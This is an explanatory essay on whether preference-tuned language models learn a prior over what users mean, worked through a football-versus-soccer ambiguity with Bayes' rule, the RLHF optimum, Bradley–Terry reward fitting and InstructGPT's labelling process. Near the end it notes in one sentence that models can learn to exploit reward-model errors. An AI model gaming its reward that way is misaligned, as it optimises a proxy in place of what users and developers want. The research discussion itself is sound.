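# Do preference-tuned language models learn a prior over what users usually mean?

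## What it would mean for a model to have a prior over user intent

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests. People leave a lot unsaid when they write to an assistant, as they do with each other. For example, someone who asks for a short summary usually has a length in mind but seldom gives it. A request is *underspecified* when it leaves out something that would settle what the user wants. The assistant normally responds anyway. Its *default reading* is the meaning it acts on when a request allows several and the context doesn't settle which one the user intends.

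In statistics, a *prior* is the set of probabilities someone assigns to the possibilities before looking at the evidence in a particular case. A language model's *prior over intent* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible meanings of a request before it has evidence about the particular user. Developers train assistants on example answers and on human judgments of which answers are better, and this could in principle teach a model what users usually mean. It is hard to settle whether it does, because the model learned from an enormous amount of text before that training and because "the model learned a prior" can refer to several different findings.

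### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Training begins with a very large body of text, much of it from the web, on which the model learns to predict each next word from the words before it. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation names George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida, and later lists calendar facts about the year 2009.

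*Instruction tuning*, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues a model's training on example requests paired with good responses. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, completes the same opening with Bush's name and dates in office, and then stops. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes instruction tuning as skewing the model's next-word probabilities towards text that follows instructions. The standard recipe around the launch of ChatGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million. According to Lambert, developers usually leave the user's words out of the training error, so the model is trained to produce responses but not to predict requests. Instruction tuning can therefore teach a model which answer goes with a question, but it doesn't directly train the model to predict who asks that question or how different people would phrase it.

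*Preference tuning* trains a model on comparisons between responses. An *annotator*, someone the developer pays to write or compare responses, looks at two responses to the same request and picks the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which takes a request and a response and returns a score that predicts the annotators' preference. The assistant then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty keeps the assistant close to the model it started from.

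*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The makers of today's leading models run many rounds of tuning and add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. "Tuning" therefore covers several procedures, and comparing a base model with a finished assistant is not enough by itself to identify which of them made the difference.

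### One question, two games

Consider the question "How long is a football game?" An American football game lasts 60 minutes on the clock and around three hours in the stadium. A soccer match lasts 90 minutes plus stoppages. (The question also leaves open whether the user wants clock time or elapsed time, a further ambiguity that can stay aside here.)

In May 2024, Zhang, Knox and Choi asked three real assistants a similar question, "Who is the highest paid football player?" (*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, 2024). GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet answered about soccer, and Gemini answered about the NFL, the American professional league. None of them asked which sport the user meant, though Claude added "(soccer)" after "football", which at least lets a user who meant another sport see how the question was interpreted.

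Suppose 70% of the users who ask "How long is a football game?" mean American football and 30% mean soccer. A model with an accurate prior, given only that question, assigns those probabilities to the two meanings.

Then some evidence arrives. Earlier in the conversation the user wrote "colour", with a *u*. Suppose 80% of the soccer askers would have written it that way and 10% of the others. Out of 100 askers, 30 mean soccer, and 24 of those write "colour". Another 70 mean American football, and 7 of those write "colour". That makes 31 people who write "colour", of whom 24 mean soccer:

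P(soccer | "colour") = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

The spelling "colour" raises the probability of soccer from 30% to 77%, which makes soccer the better guess. "Color" would have lowered it to about 9%. An assistant that always answers about American football answers about the sport they meant for 70 of the 100 askers, whereas one that switches to soccer for people who write "colour" does so for 87.

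The calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 3 to 7 for soccer. Someone asking about soccer is eight times as likely as anyone else to write "colour", so the odds become 24 to 7. The factor of eight measures the strength of the evidence and doesn't depend on the prior.

### Three things the claim can mean

The weakest version of "the model learned a prior" is that the model has a default reading. If it does, we would expect it to answer about the same sport across many samples and rewordings that preserve the question's meaning. A model that switches sports when the wording changes, regularly asks which sport the user means, or regularly answers for both would be evidence against a default. The 2024 answers look like defaults that differ between developers, although a single response from each model is weak evidence.

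Counting a model's answers to an ambiguous question asked without context cannot show whether the model has a prior over what users mean, or how strong that prior is. If a model asked about "football" assigns American football a probability of 70% and produces the answer most likely to suit the user, it will answer about American football every time. So will a model that assigns it 99%, and so will one that has a fixed association between the word and the sport but no probabilities over meanings.

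A stronger version of the claim is that the model assigns a probability to each reading and revises these probabilities on evidence. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call this ability *in-context steerability* in *Spectrum Tuning*. It requires a model to maintain a prior over many possibilities and make well-calibrated use of the information in the prompt to form a posterior, meaning the revised probabilities. In the football case, the claim would be supported if the probability of soccer rose on "colour" and fell on "color", each by roughly the right amount. The claim would be weakened if the probability didn't change, or if it changed just as much on a cue unrelated to sport or nationality.

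An early experiment offers partial support for such a prior. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, told ChatGPT and an open model, Vicuna, that the user was either British or American. They then asked for associations to 36 words, such as "bonnet", that mean different things in the two countries. ChatGPT gave the American meaning 46% of the time to the supposed American and 36% of the time to the supposed Briton; for Vicuna the figures were 62% and 33%. People shift in a similar way when they hear an accent. Both models, now very old, shifted in the right direction, but the experiment had no measure of how large the shift should have been.

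Size matters because a failure to switch readings is easy to misinterpret. If a model starts with soccer at 1% and "colour" multiplies the odds by eight as before, soccer reaches only about 7%. The model has revised its probabilities correctly, but its answer does not change, so an experimenter who looks only at answers will conclude that it ignores the user.

A model can also fail by missing the cue. Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, tested 17 models on telling nine national varieties of English apart, and even the best scored only around 70%. Every model scored below 40% on Canadian English, which the models strongly tended to call American. Canadians also complicate the football example, because they write "colour" but mostly use "football" for the North American game. In an example from the paper, a British user who tells a shopping agent to buy red pants wants underwear,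 but an agent with American defaults orders trousers.

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) gives a formal definition of intent comprehension that fits this version of the claim. A model understands intent if it produces identical distributions of responses for prompts that express the same intent and distinct distributions for prompts that express different ones. No model can meet this standard for the bare football question, because two users who type the same six words with no earlier context get the same distribution of responses, even if they meant different things. Only a prior over what users usually mean can help the model in that case.

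A still stronger claim is that the model represents the user internally, meaning that some state inside the network stands for what this user wants or where they come from, and affects the answer. Cai and colleagues suggest a more modest explanation for their own result, which is that "New York" earlier in the conversation makes some words more likely later on. Researchers look for internal representations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's internal activity. A probe that works on wordings it never saw in training is evidence for a representation, especially if altering the state changes the response. The evidence is against one if the probe does no better than a classifier that only counts words, or if altering the state has no effect.

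Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found a case where a model has the representation but uses it poorly. In the messages, people shared something they had made and wanted either recognition or criticism. A probe of a small tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, distinguished the two wishes perfectly. But the model's ordinary replies respected a wish for recognition only 65% of the time, and otherwise gave unwanted feedback. Steering the model's internal activity along a related direction raised the 65% to 98%. A model can therefore satisfy the most ambitious version of the claim and still do badly on revision. The result doesn't establish a prior, though, because every message contained a clue to what the sender wanted, so the probe detected a conclusion drawn from that clue. Finding a prior would require probing the model on the bare question, without such a clue.

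### Where a default could have come from

Suppose a tuned model does answer about American football, and does so reliably. At least three accounts of the cause are available.

On one account, pretraining supplies the prior and tuning only brings it out. Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, formalizes this idea by assuming that a writer draws an intention from a prior and then writes a message to express it. A model that had learned the distribution of text perfectly would weight its possible replies by the probability of each intention given the message, even without being given a list of intentions. Jiang proves that the gap between the model's distribution of replies and the one that fits the writer's real intention is no larger than the message's *ambiguity*, meaning the probability that the message came from some other intention. With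 the football numbers, the limit is 0.3 for someone who means American football and 0.7 for someone who means soccer. The proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. It shows how a prior over intent could arise from next-word prediction, but not that any actual base model has an accurate one.

A broader version of this idea, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, is that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and later training merely surfaces it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by estimating the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to perform well on a task. Pretrained models could perform strongly in mathematics, translation and instruction following, but sometimes only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs achieved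 the same performance. Lambert rejects the hypothesis for current frontier models, where reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing budget, and thinks the idea of drawing out latent ability fits lighter tuning better.

The amount of added information is a poor guide for default readings. "Football means soccer here" is only 26 characters long, but adding it to a prompt should be enough to reverse the default. A better test is to get the base model to answer the question, for instance by presenting it as a dialogue, and compare how often it and the tuned model choose each sport. Similar rates would suggest that the default came from pretraining. The dialogue needs careful wording because a transcript that resembles one from an American help desk is itself evidence about the user.

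Another account is that tuning changed the prior. Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were often worse than their base models at adjusting to information in the prompt. They suggest, but did not test, that tuning may induce very strong priors that examples cannot easily override. The 1% model above would behave this way. The cleanest evidence would come from tuning two copies of one base model, one on the judgments of annotators from, say, Ohio and the other on those of annotators from Lagos, and finding that the copies default to different sports. If both kept the base model's split, that would be strong evidence against this account.

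Tuning might also shift a default without teaching the model anything about users. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their theory is about the Assistant's character rather than what users mean, but a character who sounds like an American office worker would presumably take "football" to mean American football.

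Tuning may have taught models only a habit of answering at once, and nothing about what users mean. Annotators usually compare candidates for the assistant's next turn without seeing how the conversation would continue. Zhang and colleagues speculate that this could produce the habit, because a clarifying question looks unfinished next to a complete answer, even one that rests on a guess. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, report behaviour that fits. When they asked ten models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most caught between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also raised many false alarms. When the same models were asked to respond instead, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. If tuning adds only this habit, tuned models should ask fewer questions than their base models but divide their answers between soccer and American football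 in the same proportion. A split that followed the annotators' own usage would be evidence against this account.

Each of these accounts can be right about a different part of the behaviour. For example, if a base model splits 70 to 30 between two sports and its tuned version splits 99 to 1 in favour of the same one, the preference came from pretraining and the near-certainty from tuning.

### Usual among whom

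The 70% in the example was a share of the users who ask the question. Such a percentage is meaningful only for a specified group, and there are several to choose from. Pretraining data reflects people who write online, weighted by how much they write. A developer's usage records reflect its customers, weighted toward heavy users. Preference data reflects the annotators the developer hired. The group could also be everyone who might ask, including people who have never used an assistant.

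These groups can differ in what they usually mean by "football". Of the 45 national soccer associations in FIFA for which English is an official or primary language, 43 have "football" in their names, and only the American and Canadian ones use "soccer". Oh and colleagues estimate that there are 1.6 billion English speakers and that more than 80% of them do not use Standard American English. But most of an American company's customers could easily mean American football.

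The choice of group changes the probabilities. If 60% of the relevant group mean soccer, soccer is the default before there is any evidence, and "colour" raises its probability to 92% instead of 77%. A model that gives soccer 30% would be well calibrated for the first group and badly wrong for the second.

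## What the mathematics of preference training predicts

A short formula gives the probability of each response from a perfectly trained RLHF model, given the starting model, the reward model and the strength of the KL penalty. No developer trains a model to that point, but the formula shows what the training pushes towards, and it is simple enough to work through by hand for the football question.

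### The optimum

Let π0(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to request x, and let π(y|x) be the same probability for the tuned model. The reward model gives the response a score, r(x,y). RLHF looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

where E is an average over the tuned model's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the tuned model favours responses that the starting model would rarely give. The number β sets the price of moving away.

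Without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give an example in which 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% prefer another. The first gets a slightly higher reward, so the model never gives the second.

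With the penalty, both terms fit under one logarithm:

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π0) = −β · E[log(π(y|x) / (π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)))]

The values of π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z(x), gives a proper probability distribution:

π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective now equals β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π\*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the only optimum. To get π\*, multiply the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that every response with nonzero probability under the starting model also has nonzero probability at the optimum, although that probability can be very small.

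In theory, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats the two methods as equivalent for this kind of analysis.

### An update about texts

The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a prior times a likelihood gives a posterior. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r(x,y)/β) as the likelihood. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the optimum is exactly the starting model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. Korbak (2024) extends the idea in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describing alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer.

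The prior in this result is over responses, so the result does not prove that preference tuning gives a model a prior over intent. The evidence is about which texts annotators like, whereas "colour" in the football example was evidence about one user. Korbak's update also happens during training, and its result applies to everyone who sends the same words. The posterior in the theory is therefore the starting point for each user's conversation.

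### How the reward reweights intents

To get from responses to intents we need an extra assumption, the one Jiang makes, that an intention lies behind each message. The starting model's responses are then a mixture:

π0(y|x) = Σᵢ p0(i|x) · π0(y|x,i)

Here p0(i|x) is the prior over intent, and π0(y|x,i) is the distribution of replies to someone who means i. Putting this into the formula for the optimum and regrouping gives another mixture, in which the intents have new weights:

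p\*(i|x) ∝ p0(i|x) · Wᵢ, where Wᵢ = Σ_y π0(y|x,i) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Wᵢ is the average of exp(r/β) over the replies that the starting model would give if the user meant intent i. Preference tuning can therefore change the relative weights of different intents even though nobody labels them.

But Wᵢ measures how well the replies score, not how many users mean i. A good soccer answer ("90 minutes plus stoppages") is easier to write than a good American football answer, which has to explain why 60 minutes on the clock takes three hours. If annotators reward the soccer answer for being clear, soccer gains weight without the model learning anything about who asks the question.

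The exponential also favours intents whose replies vary in quality. Suppose every reply about American football scores 0, while half the soccer replies score 0.2 and the other half −0.2. The average rewards are equal, but at β = 0.1, W is 1 for American football and about 3.8 for soccer, because the exponential increases the weight of the good soccer replies more than it reduces the weight of the bad ones.

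The mixture is also only a way of writing the distribution. The algebra holds whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to an intent, so we can't use it to determine whether a model represents what users mean.

### Counting the same majority twice

Suppose "How long is a football game?" has only two possible answers, one for each sport. The starting model gives the American answer 70% of the time. When annotators compare the two answers, 70% prefer the American one.

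Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference in their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A 70/30 split corresponds to a reward gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. At the optimum, the odds of the American answer are the starting odds times exp(gap/β):

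(7/3) · exp(ln(7/3)/β) = (7/3)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1 the odds are 49 to 9, so the split becomes about 84/16. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 11 and the odds are about 11,000 to 1, which leaves soccer with roughly 0.01%.

In this example, the starting model and the annotators both put the share of askers who mean American football at 70%, and nobody believes it is 99.99%. At β = 1 the formula counts the majority twice, as if the comparisons were evidence independent of the text the model had already learned from. At β = 0.1 it counts the majority eleven times.

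Changing the starting model while keeping the same annotators shows how much of the result comes from each:

| American share in the starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 93% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 30% | 50% | 70% | 99.95% |

When the penalty is weak, the base model's prior has little effect on the final default. A base model trained mostly on British text ends up with the same default as one trained on American text, because the annotators' majority preference outweighs both priors.

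Only one of the nine combinations of starting split and penalty reproduces the annotators' 70/30 split from an even start, and Xiao and colleagues show why. The optimum matches the annotators' preferences in general only if β is 1 and the starting model gives all valid responses equal probability, which no real language model does. In their example, a population prefers apples to oranges by 70 to 30, but the model chooses apples 90% of the time. At β = 1, a starting model that chose apples 79% of the time would produce this result. Replacing the KL divergence with related measures of distance doesn't remove the bias.

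*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a weak penalty, β = 0.001, as common. With that β, if two responses start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely at the optimum. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The paper also notes that if two responses earn the same reward, their relative odds stay where the starting model put them, whatever β is. So if annotators don't care which sport an answer covers, and the answers are otherwise equally good, any default comes from the starting model.

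Under the formula, the annotators strongly affect whether a model with such a lopsided default ignores the user who wrote "colour". With "colour" in the conversation, the starting model's odds for soccer rise to 24 to 7, as calculated earlier. Suppose first that annotators overlook the spelling and still prefer the American answer by 70 to 30. At β = 1 the optimum gives soccer about 60%, down from the correct 77%. At β = 0.1 soccer gets 0.07%, so the spelling has almost no effect on what the user sees.

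Now suppose that annotators notice the spelling and prefer the soccer answer 77% of the time. The same sharpening then favours soccer, and at β = 0.1 the model almost always answers about soccer. Its probabilities are far too extreme in both conversations, but it switches to soccer when the spelling points that way. In this calculation, preference tuning makes models unresponsive to the cue only when the comparisons fail to reflect it.

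### Annotators who mean different sports

So far the 70/30 split could have been a matter of taste. When a question is ambiguous, though, annotators disagree because they read it differently and each prefers the answer to the question they had in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the sport they were thinking of.

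Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. The company asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Most users are from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This spares most users a small annoyance, but low-income students may miss aid they need.

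The Bradley–Terry model assumes one scale of quality for everyone, so when people disagree, the fitted model is a compromise between their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average chance of winning against the others. This happens because, if each pair of responses comes up equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict the same number of wins for each response as it actually had. Responses that win more often therefore get higher rewards, and nothing else about the votes affects the order.

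Suppose the football question has a third possible answer that covers both sports in a couple of sentences, and 70% of annotators have American football in mind. They like the American answer best, then the combined one, then the soccer one. The other 30% have the reverse order. The American answer beats each of the others 70% of the time, so its score is 0.7. The combined answer wins 30% of its comparisons against the American answer and 70% against the soccer answer, for a score of 0.5. The soccer answer scores 0.3, so the majority's answer gets the highest reward.

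Suppose users value an answer about the right sport at 10, the combined answer at 9 because it takes a little longer to read, and an answer about the wrong sport at 0.

| Answer | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American football only | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Both sports | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Soccer only | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |

The combined answer serves users best on average, but the reward model ranks it second because each comparison records which answer someone preferred, but not by how much. A reader who has to skip one extra sentence therefore counts as much as a reader who gets no answer.

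The optimal policy then exaggerates the ranking. Fitting Bradley–Terry to these votes gives the American answer a score 0.576 higher than the combined one. A starting model might cover both sports 80% of the time and give each single-sport answer 10% of the time. After tuning at β = 1, it would still give the combined answer 77% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would do so only about 2% of the time and would almost always guess that the user meant the American sport.

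The example assumes that annotators divide between the sports in the same proportions as users, and that each notices only one reading. It also assumes that all three answers appear equally often among the candidates, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can fit any set of scores. The values of 10, 9 and 0 are made up, and averaging them assumes that we can compare one person's annoyance with another's.

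This result depends heavily on the assumption that annotators overlook the ambiguity. Suppose some notice it and rank the combined answer first, the American one second and the soccer one last, while the rest still split 70/30. The combined answer then ranks first overall if more than two sevenths of annotators (about 29%) notice the ambiguity. Instructions that make a minority of annotators look for second readings could therefore change which answer ranks first.

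Noise in annotators' choices can also help, because the votes then carry some information about how much people care. The example assumes that annotators always pick the answer they value more, even when the difference is tiny, but real people are less consistent when two options are close. Suppose each annotator prefers the single-sport answer for their own sport to the combined answer only 73% of the time, but almost never picks the answer for the wrong sport. The combined answer then wins, with a Borda score of 0.63 against 0.61.

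Gölz and colleagues study this noisy case in general. For the worst possible population of users, they divide the best average value any model could provide by the average value users actually get. This ratio depends on k, which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. No method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee a ratio below about k/2. RLHF's ratio can be at least about k without a KL constraint, and can grow exponentially in k with one. The ratio can be even higher if developers don't choose the two responses in each comparison independently.

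Their preferred alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers win at least half of their head-to-head comparisons with any rival model's. Its worst-case guarantee comes close to the k/2 limit, but it has no advantage on the football question, because the American answer wins both of its head-to-head contests and the margin doesn't matter. Without the KL constraint, Nash learning would choose the American answer even in the noisy version, where RLHF picks the combined answer.

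Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in the version without noise, no method can always recover the missing information from comparisons alone. In the football example, suppose the combined answer were worth 1 instead of 9, say because it was long and confusing. Everyone would still rank the answers in the same order, so the comparisons would be identical, but the combined answer's average value would be 1 and the American answer would be the best choice. Ordinary preference learning does get the order right if the disagreement amounts to similar random noise around every answer's average value.

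Their proposed remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model predicts the distribution's mean and variance. The probability that response a beats response b is then the chance that a random draw from a's distribution exceeds one from b's, and training adjusts the means and variances to make the observed choices as likely as possible. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the response for reasons missing from the reward model's input.

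They tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half alone and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two together, so the method had detected the hidden difference. They then scored each response by the low end of its range of predicted scores. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the most cautious version. The cautious version was two points less accurate on helpfulness.

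For an ambiguous question, the same caution would ideally favour a combined answer, which is worth 9 to everyone, over the American answer, which is worth either 10 or 0. However, the experiment involved conflicting objectives, not conflicting readings of a question. The method also has to infer the ranges from comparisons, so it is still limited by what comparisons can reveal.

### The pull of familiar text

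A default can sharpen even if annotators have no view about which sport the user meant. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators have a *typicality bias*, a tendency to prefer familiar text regardless of its quality. They use a base model's log-probability as a measure of familiarity and split the reward into two parts:

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α · log π0(y|x)

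(They also include a noise term that is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels out.) Substituting this into the optimum gives

π\*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log π0(y|x))

The last factor is just π0(y|x) raised to the power α/β, so the two powers of π0 combine:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

If several responses are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. Any α above zero then shifts probability toward the responses that were already more likely. With α = β the exponent is 2, and a 70/30 starting split becomes 84/16. We got the same split earlier at β = 1 from annotators who preferred the American answer by 70 to 30. Someone who sees only the tuned model's answers therefore can't tell whether most annotators preferred one reading or merely liked familiar sentences.

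To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both responses to a prompt had the same rating for correctness. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with the base model GLM 4.5. An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* reports that moving a response from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical raised its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. On all 28,283 pairs, with an adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

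This is good evidence that α is positive, but we can't put 0.57 into the exponent. The estimates use the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula needs the log-probability of the whole response. The formula also assumes that the KL penalty refers to the same base model that measures familiarity, but in practice the penalty often refers to a model that has already had instruction tuning. Quality also includes more than correctness. A response may be more probable because it is clearer or better organised, so some of the apparent bias may be a sound preference for better responses.

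Typicality bias rewards familiar wording as well as familiar meaning. If each reply fits only one intent, then log π0(y|x) is the sum of log p0(i|x) and log π0(y|x,i). The first term favors answers to the reading that the base model considers usual. The second favors stock phrasing, which can favor a rarer reading. Suppose the base model gives the soccer answer 30% of the probability, always in the same form, and the American answer 70%, split equally among ten wordings. With an exponent of 2, the soccer answer has a weight of 0.3² = 0.09. Each American wording has 0.07² = 0.0049, or 0.049 for all ten, so soccer's share rises to 65%. Typicality bias therefore strengthens common readings only if their answers are about as uniform as the answers to rarer ones.

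### What the formulas leave out

Instruction tuning instead makes the example responses as probable as possible, so its optimum is the distribution of the examples. If 70% of the people who wrote example answers took "football" to be the American game, a perfectly trained model would answer that way 70% of the time. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt coincide, which is 58% for a 70/30 split and 74% for 84/16. They prove that the model's figure must approach the examples' figure as the model fits them better, though with limited data it can be too high or too low. The training objective alone therefore doesn't explain why instruction-tuned models asked to choose evenly gave the same option in over 94% of calls in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample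 from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026).

Comparing a model's instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions helps separate the effects of the two stages. If a default becomes much more lopsided after preference tuning, the sharpening described above is a plausible cause. If it is already lopsided after instruction tuning, the cause must lie in the examples, the starting model or an imperfect fit.

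Preference tuning also stops before it reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because the target itself is biased. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as only opposing the pressure to collapse, so the result depends on careful tuning. In an idealised version of training on reward, the log odds between two outcomes change linearly. On that scale, a model halfway from 70/30 to the optimum at β = 0.1 would still give the American answer at odds of about 160 to 1. But real training needn't be linear, and a published β isn't enough to predict the split without knowing how long training ran.

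Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account doesn't explain why, in experiments, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The account also takes the reward model as given, although language models can learn to exploit its errors.

The formula's largest omission is probably the choice of training prompts. It assumes the model can learn the best response to each request without affecting its responses to others, which Gölz and colleagues state is an assumption made to keep the analysis manageable. A real network uses the same parameters for all requests, so its answer to "How long is a football game?" depends on what it learned from thousands of other questions about sport, time and America. If the bare question never appears in training, the formula makes no prediction about it. A developer who trains mostly on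 clearly worded requests could end up with a model that has a strong default for ambiguous ones, even though no annotator ever chose that default.

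## How guesses about intent enter the training data

Developers rarely publish their training prompts or the instructions they give annotators. But OpenAI described both for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and its description shows where in the process someone had to decide what a user meant.

### The InstructGPT procedure

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a base model. Few people sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so annotators wrote the first prompts, inventing some tasks and basing others on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on demonstrations, offered it on a web page called the Playground, and collected the prompts customers typed there. These prompts, limited to 200 per user, made up most of the final dataset,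 which was over 96% English. The customers were an unusual group, since most had come off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.

About 40 contractors did the labelling. OpenAI asked them to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Training then had three steps:

1. Annotators wrote good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
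2. Annotators ranked between four and nine model responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This dataset had about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning raised the reward model's scores for its answers, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model produced by the first step.

An annotator's guess about what a user meant can affect many comparisons. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. If four of the responses are about American football and five are about soccer, 20 of those comparisons are between sports, and an annotator who thinks the user meant soccer will probably prefer the soccer response in all 20.

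Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who reads someone else's prompt may misunderstand what that person wanted. Annotators also couldn't see where a prompt came from or how the customer would use the answer. OpenAI's researchers answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so some of the guesses about intent came from the researchers.

The evaluation had the same weakness. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data had similar preferences. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned the first group's quirks. But both groups were mostly reading strangers' prompts, and if they misread a prompt in the same way, the model would score well for a response that matched their misreading.

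### How a majority becomes unanimous

The paper doesn't examine how these instructions affect the labeling of ambiguous prompts, but the football example shows a likely effect. Suppose every annotator knows that 70% of the people who ask "How long is a football game?" mean American football. An annotator who always chooses the American game is right for 70 of every 100 askers. One who chooses it at random 70% of the time is right for only 58 (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A conscientious annotator trying to infer the writer's intent will therefore choose American football every time, and so will everyone else, which makes the labels unanimous even though the users split 70/30.

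The earlier calculations assumed that annotators also split 70/30, but unanimous labels make the default stronger. A model perfectly fitted to unanimous example responses would answer about American football every time instead of 70% of the time. In preference tuning, the Bradley–Terry model has no finite best-fitting reward gap when one answer wins every comparison, because a larger gap always fits slightly better. If annotators mistakenly choose the other answer 1% of the time, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. If the starting model splits 70/30 and β = 1, the optimum then gives the American answer 99.6% of the time, compared with 84% when annotators split 70/30.

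These labels also don't show how common each meaning is. Annotators who always choose the more likely reading produce the same labels whether 51% or 99% of users mean American football.

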